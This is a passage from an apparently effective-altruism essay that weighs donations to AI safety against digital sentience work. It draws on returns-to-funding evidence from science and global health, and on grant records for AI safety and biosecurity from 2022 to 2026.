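So neglect is much better evidence when it comes from a difference in values. But Christiano's result covers only opportunities that society is almost willing to fund, and an idea that nobody takes seriously could be arbitrarily bad. The donor should also be compared with the *marginal* investor, the person who cares least about a cause among those who still invest in it, rather than with the average citizen. The people who already fund digital sentience probably think much like other longtermists, so K may be close to 1 for a longtermist donor, even though most of the public gives the subject no thought.

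Indifference can also make a cause harder to advance. Forethought points out that if people underestimate the risk of extinction, better information may be enough to make them act, since they already want to live. Persuading them to care about something new is harder, and some may oppose welfare rights for AI systems out of self-interest. Christiano's reasoning therefore applies better to things a donor can buy directly, such as a study of possible signs of sentience, than to advocacy, where the donor is trying to create the missing concern.

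*Why I'm working on AI welfare*, written for an online debate week in 2024, attributes the neglect of digital sentience mostly to a lack of concrete opportunities to contribute, not to how people ranked the cause. That answers the argument that informed funders had rejected it as unimportant, but it also means a donor would have found little to fund. *Digital minds in 2025* later reported that Good Ventures appeared open to grants in this area, so its earlier absence did not mean it had permanently ruled out the field.

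Selection by earlier funders is a serious problem for comparing the two causes at a single date, but less so for an argument based on how funding has changed. If AI safety funding grew because some of its supporters became rich, the growth is no new evidence about the quality of the work, and marginal value should have fallen. If it grew because funders found better projects, the growth is itself a sign of quality. Both seem to have happened, in unknown proportions.

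Some critics prefer to estimate cost-effectiveness directly instead of using neglectedness as a shortcut. Under the 80,000 Hours definitions, anyone who can estimate importance, tractability and neglectedness already has enough information to calculate the marginal value of another dollar. A donor with a good estimate of what a bednet costs and how many deaths it prevents doesn't need to know how much the world spends on malaria. A direct estimate also avoids assuming that returns diminish.

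They are right in principle, but almost no such estimates exist here. In *Making AI Welfare an EA priority requires justifications*, a commenter was surprised that nobody during the debate week had attempted a comparison, "however rough", of AI welfare with factory farming. Until such estimates exist, the size of a field is one of the few things a donor can check.

### Fields too small to work well or to absorb much money

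In a competitive industry, a firm with increasing returns can expand, undercut its rivals and keep growing until further growth no longer lowers its costs. Economists can therefore expect established firms to face constant or diminishing returns. Charities have no equally reliable way to grow to that point. A research group that could triple its output by doubling its budget may never convince donors of this, and so may stay too small.

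Digital sentience work could well be small enough that returns are still increasing. In *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, Birnbaum (2026) estimates that the field probably has fewer than 50 full-time workers and funding in the low millions of dollars, compared with a few thousand full-time researchers and a few hundred million dollars for AI safety. 80,000 Hours thinks returns may still be increasing in a field of about 100 people, which is larger than Birnbaum's estimate for digital sentience.

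Suppose a neglected field needs $6 million a year to sustain a training programme and a few stable research groups, but has only $4 million, and individual projects achieve little until those are in place. A foundation that adds $2 million makes possible everything the field can do at that size. A donor who adds $10,000 achieves almost nothing unless others give the rest. In this example, the field is a good choice for the foundation but a gamble for the small donor, contrary to the usual advice that small donors should look for small causes.

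Fast growth in the field's funding also doesn't count against it while the field is below its efficient size. This seems likely to matter for a few years at most, since Birnbaum already sees attention and funding rising, and 50 people is not far from 100.

The opposite problem is that a tiny field may run out of good projects after a few million dollars. MacAskill, who warned that the neglected areas can absorb few people for now, compares them to work on AI takeover and biological risks in about 2014. *Why I'm working on AI welfare* is more optimistic. Its author had feared finding nothing useful to do, but ended up with a couple of years' worth of achievable projects and a list that was still growing. (That is a backlog for one researcher, so it says little about how many dollars the field could use.)

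The same essay suggests that AI welfare should grow to about 5% of the resources going into AI safety, and calls for more rigorous models before any growth beyond that. That would be $15 million a year if AI safety receives $300 million, or $50 million if it receives $1 billion. Even the smaller figure is several times AI welfare's current funding, which is in the low millions. But the essay's proposal, which comes from an advocate of the field, would still leave about nineteen dollars in AI safety for each dollar in AI welfare. A shortage of projects is a much stronger objection to a large transfer than to a small donation.

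### Rising returns in AI safety, and spending on capabilities

At any given level of funding, an extra dollar for AI safety may do more now than it once would have. The argument from growth leaves this out because it assumes a fixed curve of diminishing returns. MacAskill's series describes such a change over the past decade. Work on AI takeover once seemed so speculative that there was almost nowhere to donate apart from two small institutes. Research then clarified which approaches were promising, progress in machine learning gave researchers real systems to study, and new organisations formed that could take on money and staff, so donors now have dozens to fund.

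Past spending can raise the value of later spending. Research on HIV made treatment cheaper, so a dollar spent on medication now saves more years of life than it once did. Similarly, a method for reading the internal workings of an AI model could make every later safety project that uses it more productive.

A large enough rise in the curve could undo the whole effect of the boom, as in the earlier example where AI safety work became twice as valuable. But only improvements since the boom began can offset it, because anyone comparing the two causes in 2023 should already have counted the progress made since 2015. Forethought also uses this history to argue that today's neglected areas will become tractable too if people invest in them early. One difference is how much time the new fields have. The supplement notes that work in these areas looks comparatively better if human-level AI is at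 least three years away, since new fields take years to produce results.

Another defence of AI safety funding compares it with spending on AI capabilities. Developers spend far more on making AI systems more powerful than anyone spends on safety, so safety can look neglected even after its funding has grown sixfold. Whether this affects how much good the next dollar does depends on why the comparison should matter.

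Suppose the chance of a good outcome equals safety's share of all AI spending, and capabilities spending is $200 billion a year. Raising safety spending from $100 million to $600 million then lowers the value of the next safety dollar by only about 0.5%, compared with 83% under logarithmic returns. In this model, the growth in safety funding is too small to matter, so the argument for switching causes fails. But if capabilities spending doubles to $400 billion, the value of the next safety dollar falls by half, because it adds less to safety's share. So if that share is what matters, rapid growth in capabilities spending weakens the case for giving to safety, unless it also raises the stakes.

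If the ratio of safety spending to capabilities spending doesn't matter, the comparison shows only that the world spends too little on safety, which is very likely true. Forethought calculates that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country by 0.1 percentage points, based on what the US government assumes people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. But two causes can both be badly underfunded while one still does more good per dollar. Spending on digital sentience is also an even smaller fraction of capabilities spending than safety spending is. Without a reason to think that the returns to safety work depend on the ratio, this objection gives little support for spending the next dollar on safety.

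### When each kind of work makes the other more valuable

In MacAskill's framework, the expected value of the future is roughly Surviving multiplied by Flourishing, so progress on either makes progress on the other more valuable. These effects are very uneven if Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%. One more percentage point of Flourishing is then worth 0.8% of the best feasible future. If AI safety work raised Surviving to 90%, that point would be worth 0.9%, and even at 100% it would be worth only 1%. But doubling Flourishing to 20% would double the value of every point of Surviving.

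On these numbers, success in AI safety can make moral circle work at most a quarter more valuable, while success in improving the future could make AI safety several times more valuable. Neither effect matters much to a donor choosing between them this year, because one year's grants will probably change both figures only slightly.

The two factors may also be correlated. Forethought's supplement gives an example in which we are equally likely to live in a well-run world, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19%, or a badly run one, with a 38% risk and Flourishing at 1%. Average Flourishing is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world, so expected Flourishing is only 1.9%. Preventing catastrophe is then worth about a fifth of what the 10% average implies. The supplement notes that the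 correlation could go the other way. For example, if AI algorithms can become extremely efficient, both the risk of takeover and the value of a good future may be higher. Either way, the correlation affects how the two causes compared before the boom, and growth in funding doesn't change the correlation.

AI safety and digital sentience are also linked more directly. *Why I'm working on AI welfare* says that understanding the interests and motivations of AI systems should help alignment researchers, but that some methods of controlling AI systems might mistreat them. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* says that people working on other AI problems may oppose advocacy for digital minds for fear that it will draw attention away from their own work. Help with alignment is a reason to fund particular digital sentience projects, such as research on what AI systems want, but not a general reason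 to prefer the field, since a donor who wants better alignment can usually fund alignment work directly.

### Why digital minds need more than scale and neglectedness

Birnbaum at first strongly expected that digital minds might be a top cause, but became more sceptical after a conference on AI consciousness and welfare. The stakes still seemed potentially enormous, but the available ways to influence the outcome looked weaker. Birnbaum accepts that conscious AI is possible in principle, that there could be vast numbers of digital minds, and that very few people work on the issue. But to rank it against other causes, a donor also needs to know whether the work can succeed, whether it has to happen now, and whether others would do it later anyway.

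The answer depends on which of two aims a donor has. One is to help the first digital minds, which matters most if they arrive soon and in large numbers. But such advanced AI systems would probably also be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so AI safety would be a precondition for things going well for them. Researchers also lack reliable signs of consciousness, which makes it hard to tell whether a given measure would help an AI system, harm it or do nothing.

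Alternatively, the donor might want to shape how digital minds are treated over the very long run. But later researchers, with help from advanced AI, could probably rediscover any basic insight that people reach today. This is less of a problem for AI safety, because nobody can prevent a takeover that has already happened.

Supporters reply that early choices may be hard to reverse. Birnbaum reports Andreas Mogensen's suggestion that factory farming may persist largely because it became entrenched before people had seriously thought about it. *Is AI welfare work puntable* argues that protections for AI systems may cost developers more as the systems become more profitable, so it is better to establish norms while the protections cost less.

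A wise future society might settle these questions itself. According to the same essay, this possibility makes early AI welfare work a few times less valuable, not hundreds of times less, because there is a decent chance that values will become fixed before such a society has time to reflect, or that they will never become fixed. A very large problem can still be worth funding after that discount. But the discount is larger than the twofold shift in the earlier example, so it could easily decide the matter for a donor who already thought AI safety and digital sentience were close in value.

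Neglectedness also doesn't single out digital minds, because insect welfare is neglected too. Birnbaum relays an uncertain estimate that 10 to 15 people work on it full-time. Farmers may already keep tens of billions of insects or more, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, projects that the number will reach between 1.8 trillion and 17.3 trillion by 2033. The evidence that insects are sentient is contested, but it is currently stronger than the evidence for AI systems. Someone who chooses digital minds because so few people work on them should explain why they passed over insects. Possible answers, such as the greater number of minds that computers might one day support, rely on scale or tractability rather than neglectedness.

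Digital sentience may still be a good cause. Low spending and high stakes are enough to justify finding out more about it, but moving a large amount of money to it from AI safety would require evidence that the money would change something.

### Evidence that could settle these disagreements

Foundations could use their own files to clear up much of the dispute about selection, since they should know why they turned down digital sentience proposals. A rejection counts against the field only if the foundation expected little impact, not if it had some other concern, such as its reputation.

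Grantmakers could test whether small fields run out of good projects by scoring proposals on a fixed scale as a field's budget grows. If the best unfunded proposal is nearly as good at $15 million a year as it was at $5 million, the field can use more money. Grantmakers could also test whether the return curve for AI safety has risen by asking assessors to score the weakest projects funded in 2023 and in 2026, without telling them which year each came from. If the scores were similar despite several-fold growth in spending, that would mean new opportunities had kept pace with spending.

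Increasing returns are harder to test because digital sentience work is a single case and has not grown much. Records from other young fields could show how often output rises faster than spending, and measured returns in science and health give some idea of what happens once fields are larger. The closest comparison is AI safety in about 2014, but that field went on to grow, and a sample of fields chosen that way would leave out those that never did.

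Spending totals alone can't settle the comparison with capabilities. It would help to know whether safety methods developed for one generation of AI models still work on the next. If they do, safety researchers don't have to match each increase in capabilities spending. The ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending matters more if every new model needs its own safety work from scratch.

If alignment teams began to use the results of digital sentience research, that would be evidence that it directly benefits AI safety. The larger claim that the two multiply each other's value depends on estimates of how good the future could be and how far it will fall short. Anthis and MacAskill based their estimates largely on philosophical argument and intuition, and grant records can't be used to check those estimates.

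## Measured returns to spending in science and global health

Since AI safety and moral circle work have no agreed measure of output, the best evidence on how fast returns fall comes from science and global health. Most of the science studies report a slope, b, meaning that output rises by about b% when spending rises by 1%. At b = 0.5, for example, doubling spending raises output by 41%. The elasticity of returns, η, is 1 − b. Returns don't diminish when b = 1, and they are close to logarithmic (η = 1) when b is near 0.

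Giving one laboratory a bigger grant is different from giving a research area a bigger budget, because a funder can spread the bigger budget over more laboratories. Trends over decades also depend on how many easy discoveries remain. A funding boom is most like a bigger budget for a whole research area, unless the field has nobody new to fund.

### Bigger grants for the same researcher

*Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) studied 374 Canadian university researchers who won grants in 2002 from the country's main funder of basic science. It compared each researcher's funding over four years with four measures of output.

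| Output | b, animal biology | b, chemistry | b, ecology and evolution | Implied η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.61 |
| Citations to those papers | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Citations to the best-cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.21 to 0.43 |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.57 to 0.78 |

Nearly all the slopes are below 1, so researchers with larger grants generally produced less per dollar. The slope of 1.14 is not statistically distinguishable from 1. But grant size explained at most 28% of the variation in output, and some of the slopes are fragile. Excluding animal biologists who received less than about $25,000 a year raises the slope for papers in that field from 0.40 to 0.98, which implies that returns hardly diminish. The last row of the table may also overstate how quickly returns diminish. When Fortin and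 Currie directly compared two small grants with one grant of twice the size, the two small grants yielded only 20% more highly cited papers, which corresponds to an η of about 0.26.

Other results in the same study suggest that returns fall faster. Researchers whose funding rose in the following four years did not become more productive on average. Those who also held a grant from the federal health research agency, which was typically much larger, did no better than those who didn't. Better researchers also probably win larger grants, in which case the slopes partly reflect the researchers' ability rather than the effect of the money.

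Who gets a grant may matter more than how large it is. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used a survey that asked professors at about 150 major US institutions how much salary they would give up for more research money or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for an extra dollar of research funding. The researchers used such answers to estimate how productive each professor expected to be. By these estimates, a professor at the 90th percentile was about 29 times as productive as one at the 10th percentile in the same narrow field.

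Bertolotti and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because it rests on hypothetical choices and the professors' own beliefs. They also assume how returns to funding diminish, so their model can't be used to estimate η. Even a gap a quarter as large would exceed the sixfold fall in marginal value that sixfold funding growth causes at η = 1. A donor who can identify unusually good AI safety researchers may therefore do better by funding them than by funding an average project in a less crowded field.

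### Bigger budgets for a research area

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, provides a better test of what happens when a whole area gets more money. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) divided NIH grants from 1980 to 2005 into 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific approach and year, then counted the patents that companies later obtained in each area.

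The NIH may give more money to areas that are already promising. To get around this problem, the economists used a quirk in its rules. Review committees rank the applications in their own scientific area. Each institute then combines the rankings and funds applications in order until its budget runs out. Two areas can have equally good applications near the cut-off, but one can still get more of its applications funded. This extra funding looks random once the economists control for the applications' scores.

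An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents. The average research area had about $41 million and 24.8 related patents, or 6.1 patents per $10 million, so the extra money produced 44% as many patents per dollar as average. If output follows a power law, the exponent b is 0.44 and η, which equals 1 − b, is 0.56. Counting only patents that directly cite NIH-funded research gives an η of 0.28. These estimates are imprecise, since the 95% interval around the 2.7 patents runs from about zero to 5.3, which would allow any η from about 0.1 to 1.

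Estimating η from these figures is also problematic because the study fits a straight line, which cannot show returns falling within an area. The results show only that marginal output is lower than average output. Part of that gap may come from patents that companies would have obtained without NIH money, which would make 0.56 too high.

Among the study's 8,704 funded grants near the cut-off, ranking one place higher was associated with 0.007 more papers, compared with an average of 7.26. Even a 50-place difference would correspond to only about 5% more papers, and the relationship was not statistically significant. So a modest budget increase would probably have paid for projects about as good as the last ones funded. However, Azoulay and colleagues cite a study by Li and Agha in which reviewers' scores did predict results across all funded grants, so a very large increase would probably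 reach weaker projects.

About half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address, so measuring returns only within the funded disease would have missed them. Measuring returns within a single field could likewise miss the value of digital sentience research to alignment, or of alignment research to digital sentience.

### Productivity as science grows

*Below the Surface* (2026) reports that, over the long run, research effort is rising substantially while research productivity is declining sharply. Total output per person has stayed fairly flat, but breakthroughs per person have fallen.

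Even if papers per researcher stay constant as the number of researchers grows, returns measured in breakthroughs diminish. Breakthroughs seem to be the more relevant measure for AI safety, since a thousand competent papers might not produce a method that works on a dangerous system.

However, turning this trend into a value for η would be a mistake, because later researchers face harder problems but also have better tools. In some fields, they also spend more of their time competing for grants, because the number of researchers has grown faster than funding.

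### What the global health bars mean

Global health funders estimate the value of their grants before making them. A funding bar is roughly the cost-effectiveness of the weakest grant a funder will make. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving both lowered their bars in 2026, but they measure them in different units.

GiveWell (2026) compares grants with a benchmark based on giving cash to people who live on $2.15 a day. It counts doubling one such person's consumption as one unit of value, and its figures imply that the benchmark produces a unit for about $330. A grant at GiveWell's new bar of 6 times the benchmark therefore has to produce a unit, or something GiveWell values equally, for about $55. The benchmark leaves out some benefits of cash, such as lower mortality. GiveWell now thinks that the main programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, is three to four times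 as cost-effective as the benchmark, which would make a grant at the new bar only 1.5 to 2 times as cost-effective as that programme.

Coefficient Giving instead compares grants to the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. According to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), a grant at 1,000 times that value (written 1,000x) could save a year of healthy life for $100. The old bar of 2,000x required saving a year of healthy life for $50.

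Coefficient Giving estimates that 1,000x in its units is roughly 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell's bar of 6 times its benchmark is therefore about 1,300x, so GiveWell still has the stricter bar. Coefficient Giving wants the two bars to be equal, and says it may raise its own or send GiveWell more money if GiveWell doesn't lower its bar further.

### What the 2026 changes imply about returns

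GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants in 2025, and GiveWell expects about $1 billion or more in 2026. Earlier in 2026, GiveWell had lowered its bar for grants from 8 to 6 times its benchmark. If nothing else had changed, a 25% fall in marginal value after 2.4-fold growth in grants would imply an η of about 0.33, close to the 0.375 that Coefficient Giving once used for GiveWell's grants.

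But GiveWell's research team also grew from 38 to 79 people in two years, so it could find more and larger good grants. Cuts to government aid left urgent gaps, and GiveWell had spent around $50 million on them by July. Without these new opportunities, the same growth in funding would have forced GiveWell to lower its bar further, so 0.33 probably understates how fast returns fall on a fixed set of opportunities. GiveWell also lowered its bar before Coefficient Giving announced its gift in July, and may have to lower it again.

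Another figure from the same announcement gives a very different η. GiveWell estimates that the lower bar may lead to around $90 million in grants this year that it might not otherwise have made. In a year with $1 billion of grants, that is an increase of about 10%, which implies an η of about 3. At an η of 0.375, the same cut to the bar would have more than doubled the amount GiveWell could spend.

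The most likely explanation is that GiveWell's researchers have had only a few months to look for programmes rated between 6 and 8, and partners need time to expand. Most of this year's growth therefore seems to have come from grants that would have cleared the old bar. Returns can fall much more steeply when a funder has to spend quickly than when it has several years to search.

Coefficient Giving's own history shows how much the answer depends on what else is happening:

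| Period | Change in assets | Change in bar | η if nothing else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | Down by about a third | About 1,150x to just over 2,000x | About 1.4 |
| 2023 to 2025 | Up by about half | About 2,100x to 2,000x | About 0.1 |

In 2023, Berger and Oehlsen of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) attributed the rise in the bar partly to the fall in assets. Open Philanthropy had also found better causes to fund and planned to give a larger share to preventing global catastrophes. By 2025 the assets had recovered, but according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), promising new areas had reduced the need to lower the bar. New opportunities pushed the bar up in both periods, so the 1.4 figure is too high and the 0.1 figure is too low.

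In July 2026 Coefficient Giving halved the bar to about 1,000x and raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. It expected much more money in later years, from both Good Ventures and other funders, and wanted to spend some of its own first, for much the same reasons that Kaufman gave for donating early. The lower bar doesn't mean that its earlier grants had become half as good. Halving the bar would fit a doubling of expected money at η = 1, or a quadrupling at η = 0.5, but Coefficient Giving hasn't said how much it expects. It calls the gift a one-off and warns that the future money may never arrive, since much of it depends on very volatile assets.

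Coefficient Giving would have had a reason for the change even without new money. It thinks advanced AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for global health donations. That is a reason to spend sooner, which means accepting a lower bar today.

Estimating η from the growth of the GiveWell gift would also be wrong, because Coefficient Giving deliberately sends GiveWell a large share of any increase, thinking that returns there fall more slowly than in its other global health work. Berger and Oehlsen give two reasons. GiveWell has many other donors, who already pay for its best opportunities, so Coefficient Giving's money goes to a flatter part of the returns curve. GiveWell also mostly funds goods such as bednets and medicines, and a charity can supply more of these more easily than a research or advocacy group can find more good people.

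### How far the results apply to young fields

AI safety and moral circle work both consist mainly of research and advocacy, so bednets are a poor guide to them. Berger and Oehlsen's reasoning suggests an η closer to 1, which they describe as a starting assumption. The NIH study measured research directly and its estimates are lower, mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, though its margin of error includes 1. In the earlier example, where AI safety funding grows sixfold and moral circle funding threefold, the shift toward moral circle work is a factor of 2 at η = 1, but only about 1.2 at η = 0.3.

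I would trust the NIH result more for AI safety than for digital sentience.

The average NIH research area in the study, weighted toward the larger ones, had 11 grants and about $41 million, several times the yearly funding of the whole digital sentience field. The median NIH institute also receives 750 applications a year, so a windfall immediately funds a project that someone has already planned. A small field may have no planned projects waiting for money, in which case funders first have to persuade people to enter the field.

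The evidence on small groups is thin. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reviews earlier work and reports that research groups reach critical mass at around five to eight members, but it finds no conclusive evidence of economies of scale. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* warns that small groups often lack the critical mass for transformative work. These findings give some support to the idea that returns in digital sentience work can rise at first, but the threshold applies to each research group rather than to the whole field. A field of 50 people could already have six groups of eight. If its researchers mostly work alone or in pairs, a grant that brings one group up to five or six people might do more good than several grants to start new groups.

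Results also take a long time to appear. Only 20% of NIH grants from the early 1980s had produced research relevant to a patent within ten years, although later grants were faster. Even if people agreed on a measure of output for AI safety, it would be too early to judge most of the funding from 2025 and 2026.

Experts can estimate the value of grants in advance instead, but they disagree most about grants that resemble AI safety work. In 2025 GiveWell and Coefficient Giving each assessed a sample of the other's global health grants. Coefficient Giving reports that its estimates for GiveWell's grants averaged 1.11 times GiveWell's. For its own grants, which include more speculative policy work and research, its estimates were roughly 3 times GiveWell's. A similar exercise in 2022, with different researchers and grants, had found a gap of only 1.27 times.

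Partly because of this exercise, Coefficient Giving changed its conversion between the two sets of units by 44%, a bigger change than GiveWell's cut from 8 to 6. The two organisations have similar aims and a long history of working together, and they were assessing grants whose benefits they can at least express in years of healthy life. With estimates this rough, a funder could halve the marginal value of its AI safety grants without being able to detect the change.

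## Grant records for AI safety and biosecurity since 2022

Funding for catastrophe prevention has boomed twice since 2022, and the first boom lasted less than a year. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund, which planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly up to $1 billion, in its first year, according to Fortune (2022). The fund said it had awarded $160 million by September. FTX collapsed in November, and a second Fortune (2022) article reports that the fund's team resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

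The fund awarded more to biosecurity than to AI safety. In the comments on *Historical EA funding data*, a 2022 tally of public grants, a reader splits $97 million of the fund's longtermist grants into $30 million for biosecurity, $20 million for AI, and the rest for areas such as economic growth. Some recipients never got the money, so 2022 is an awkward base year for measuring growth in funding.

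The fund's expected grants mattered more than its actual grants. According to Berger (2024), *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Open Philanthropy had predicted that the fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of future philanthropic money for catastrophic risks by more than half. Assuming logarithmic returns, it concluded that the marginal dollar in this area had become more than twice as cost-effective, which was one of its reasons for aiming to roughly double its own spending there.

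That is the reverse of the argument from funding growth. A funder that accepted this reasoning in 2023 should make the opposite adjustment once it expects large new donations to AI safety.

### How Open Philanthropy reset its bar

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped. In November it paused most new longtermist grants while it decided how much to raise its standard for funding.

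*We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky 2023) describes how Open Philanthropy chose its new bar for longtermist grants. Team leaders ranked nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-linked funders, and Karnofsky merged the rankings and divided them into tiers. The first million dollars of a grant sometimes ranked much higher than the next million, because of diminishing returns within a project. Staff then worked out how much they could spend each year if the money had to last between 20 and 50 years, and looked for a cut-off that fit that budget.

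They decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and tier five under some conditions. About 40% of the money they granted in those 18 months would have qualified for the top four tiers, and about 70% for the top five. Karnofsky's point estimate was that 55% would have cleared the new bar. The public database lists 142 longtermist grants worth about $235 million for the period, so the new bar would have excluded roughly $100 million of that total.

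The ranking is unusually direct evidence about where the margin was during the first boom, but it shows only the order of the grants. Nobody outside Open Philanthropy can tell whether a tier-five grant was 10% worse than a tier-three grant or ten times worse, so the ranking doesn't give a value for η. Karnofsky had seen several attempts to estimate value per dollar directly, but trusted none of them enough to overrule the informal ranking.

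One grant that fell below the new bar was for Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford. Berger says FTX's large commitments had made money look abundant and lowered Open Philanthropy's bar. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy asked the venue's owner to sell it. Berger doesn't count the changed assessment as a mistake in itself, because if all of a funder's grants still look good after its expected funding halves, it was spending too cautiously before.

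### Flat totals until 2024

Open Philanthropy kept the higher bar, and its grantmaking on catastrophic risks had not increased much by the end of 2023. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) updates the earlier tally and adjusts for inflation. One commenter calculates from it that longtermist funding fell 13% between 2022 and 2024. The update's first version described a steady decline in effective altruist funding overall, but the author withdrew some of its conclusions after readers supplied figures for missing funders such as Founders Pledge and Longview.

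A rough check on Open Philanthropy alone also suggests little change. Berger, in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, reports over $650 million in grants for all causes in 2022, and says that longtermist areas had received about 30% of everything Open Philanthropy had given by then. If the same share applied in 2022, those areas got about $195 million that year. Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, later reported $198 million for AI safety and biosecurity in 2024. (The 2022 figure also includes community-building, so the match is looser than it looks.)

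The total stayed flat, but a larger share went to AI. A quick look at Open Philanthropy's grants, reported in the update, showed more money for AI and about the same as before for other longtermist areas. A commenter was puzzled that funding for those other areas had held steady, since several well-known groups working on other catastrophic risks had shrunk.

Smaller funders did not make up the difference. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, long financed by the investor Jaan Tallinn and focused mostly on AI risk, gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026.

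### The surge of 2025 and 2026

The second boom shows up most clearly in Coefficient Giving's own figures:

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million by September |

Funding for both causes roughly doubled in 2025 and grew faster in 2026. AI safety funding will have grown about sixfold in two years if Coefficient Giving meets its forecast, and biosecurity funding had already grown fivefold with months of 2026 left.

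Biosecurity's growth looks smaller when measured from 2022. The Future Fund alone awarded as much to biosecurity in part of that year as Open Philanthropy did in all of 2024. The commenter who split up the fund's grants found another $14.4 million from Open Philanthropy in the early 2022 records, bringing the total to at least $44 million. Biosecurity funding has grown about 3.4-fold from that base.

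The $1 billion is for AI alone, because Coefficient Giving reports biosecurity separately, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, by one of its AI grantmakers, puts "AI grantmaking" from Good Ventures at around $1 billion. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from a platform that funds AI safety projects, differs in one place, where it describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks generally. The total for AI may be somewhat higher, since Coefficient Giving's description of the $1 billion doesn't mention AI governance and the grantmaker's figure leaves out other donors.

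Coefficient Giving warned in its March 2026 annual letter that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because helping to start new organisations takes so much staff time. But in August it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

The surprise matters because, on Todd's reasoning, only unexpected money lowers expected returns. If the largest funder was unsure in March that its giving would grow much, most small donors probably hadn't expected the growth either. That strengthens the argument for switching causes, at least relative to a 2024 or 2025 baseline.

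The grant record weakens the argument for giving the next dollar to moral circle work if the baseline is what donors expected in early 2022. The Future Fund planned to give up to $1 billion in its first year, about what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. A donor who believed that plan, and expected tens of billions to follow, has seen funding arrive late rather than exceed expectations.

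### Whether good projects grew as fast as the money

In early 2024 Berger estimated that the set of catastrophic-risk opportunities above Open Philanthropy's funding bar had been growing by around 50% a year, though growth may have slowed recently. At 50% a year, it would have grown 2.25-fold between 2024 and 2026.

If the number of opportunities at every level of quality grew by that factor, a sixfold rise in spending would affect marginal value as much as a 2.7-fold rise would with a fixed set of opportunities. At η = 1, the next dollar would keep about 38% of its earlier value, compared with 17% if no new opportunities had appeared.

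If opportunities grew 50% a year, they would have multiplied about fivefold in the four years since 2022, which could match the growth in spending. But Berger's estimate describes the years before 2024, and Coefficient Giving has not published a newer one. The people who made the estimate also chose the bar a project had to clear to count. If grantmakers judged projects more generously over time without noticing, the number of opportunities would seem to grow even if the field had not changed.

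### Gaps in the grant databases

Coefficient Giving's public database doesn't show the 2026 boom. Manifund counted $409 million in the database for 2025, across a fund for AI and another for catastrophic-risk opportunities, but only $287 million for 2026 by mid-October. The database didn't yet include the $160 million grant to Resolution, a grant of more than $70 million to the research group Redwood, or $10 million for a mathematics institute working on AI safety.

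Besides being delayed, entries also move between years or categories. For example, the 2025 total for the catastrophic-risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks. Berger (2025) says in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the database gives an increasingly inaccurate picture because it generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and over $200 million in 2025.

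A grant can be in the data but missing from the AI total because of its label. In 2022 a reader of *Historical EA funding data* compared the Future Fund's $20 million for AI with Open Philanthropy's $1.8 million and concluded that the newer funder was giving ten times as much. The tally's author replied that Open Philanthropy sometimes gave a grant two labels, "Longtermism" and a narrower AI label, but the downloadable file kept only one. One AI grant of over $13 million, from March 2022, was labeled only "Longtermism" in the file.

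Manifund has tried to fill such gaps with a database, Trace. *Announcing Trace* reported $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in August 2026, and by November the total was $3.5 billion. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some totals are Manifund's best guesses. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, Trace lists individual grants for only 9% of an estimated $47 million.

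These errors mostly make funding in recent years look smaller than it was, so a database downloaded in 2026 will tend to understate growth. Recorded funding for the same years will be higher in a 2028 download.

### Manifund's list of funders

Manifund's November bulletin is the best single source for the whole field. Its table covers thirteen funders, whose AI safety giving totals about $0.57 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, a 3.3-fold increase.

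| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

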